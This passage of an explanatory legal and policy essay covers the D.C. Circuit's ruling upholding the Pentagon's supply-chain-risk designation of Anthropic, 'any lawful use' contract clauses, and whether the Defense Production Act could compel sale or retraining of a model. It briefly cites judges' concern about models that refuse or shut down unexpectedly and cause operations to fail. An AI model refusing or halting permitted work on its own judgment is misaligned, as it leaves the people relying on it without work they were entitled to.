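Hegseth's other designation relied on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Challenges to such a designation go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September that court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one.

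The 2018 law is broader than the one Lin considered. It covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had ample support for finding such a risk. Anthropic admitted it built restrictions into Claude, and the argument over the military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" of models that shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

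Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude away from autonomous weapons. The judges cited the model's unpredictability to explain why the Pentagon might distrust Anthropic, but it is at least as good a reason not to let the model fire weapons.

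The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had told Anthropic promptly about the exclusion and then given it a fair chance to respond. On free speech, Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) sets out the court's timeline. The Pentagon gave Anthropic the 2025 agreement although the company had campaigned for AI safety for years, and it kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term.

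Lin had answered a similar argument by pointing out that the restrictions themselves had been in place for two years without provoking a designation. Both observations are accurate. Anthropic rejected the term and criticised it in public at almost the same time, so it is hard to tell whether the Pentagon was punishing the refusal or the criticism. The order that cut off all military contractors is easier to explain as a punishment than as a precaution, because it covered business unrelated to defence.

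Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the statute did not authorise the action against Anthropic. She therefore did not need to decide whether the action violated the First Amendment. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points even though Congress's own statements suggest that the law was aimed at other threats. The trade association CCIA, which had backed Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. This seems right, because a supplier that insists on any restriction the Pentagon dislikes now has to consider whether the Pentagon will call it manipulation.

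Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that day that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court seems not to have ruled on the petition by early December.

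For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and its unrelated business with military contractors.

Judge Lin ruled on whether the government could punish Anthropic for its public stand. The D.C. Circuit ruled on whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier that would not accept its terms. Both decisions are consistent with a developer's freedom to decline a sale, but neither court decided whether Claude was fit for autonomous weapons or whether a developer ever has a duty to refuse.

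### "Any lawful use" in future contracts

If every Pentagon contract for AI must allow any lawful use, as Hegseth's January order requires, a developer can no longer sell the Pentagon a model with a contractual restriction on a use it considers unsafe. It can still supply the model with a warning, negotiate technical safeguards as OpenAI did, or decline the contract. A developer with one serious concern may therefore have to withhold its model from a lot of harmless work, such as logistics and translation.

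The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, proposed something similar for civilian agencies. A draft clause in March 2026 would have banned AI systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies, but a revised draft in June dropped that ban.

The March wording was a poor way to protect the government from suppliers' politics. A supplier may have its own policies against tracking protesters and against calculating drug doses with an untested model, but the second policy protects the agency from bad work. A better clause would let a supplier refuse a use because its model was unfit for it, provided the supplier gave the agency its test results and said what result would lead it to reconsider.

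Even under an "any lawful use" clause, a developer can tell the agency in writing where its model fails. This disclosure also gives the developer some protection from liability under the False Claims Act.

### What refusing cost, and whether the government can compel a sale

Anthropic had to expect to lose the Pentagon's business, but the bans threatened much more. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts about working with it. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by several billion dollars.

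The government answered that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her preliminary order had blocked most of the measures since 26 March. The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic in April, when it declined to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the court describing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

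A company as large as Anthropic could afford to refuse and to fight two lawsuits. A small developer that depends on military contracts probably could not, and might accept the clause even if its tests showed that its model was unfit for the use. The designation may also discourage other developers from objecting, even when they have good evidence that a use is unsafe.

The Defense Production Act might go further and force a developer to sell. It lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so no court had to decide how the Act applies to AI. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier may reject such an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. It is unclear whether a usage policy counts as one of those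 terms.

It is even less clear that the Act could make a developer retrain a model to remove its refusals. An order to deliver an existing product resembles what the government has long required of manufacturers, but retraining would mean designing a new product. The government might not have needed to order delivery or retraining of Claude Gov, because the Pentagon already had a copy that Anthropic could not switch off, and the president threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during the phase-out.

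A model that is unfit for autonomous weapons would still be unfit if the government forced its developer to supply it. The developer could no longer keep it out of use, but its engineers would still know more than anyone else about how the model fails. The developer should then give the military's reviewers its full test results, and the reviewers should have the authority to stop the weapon.
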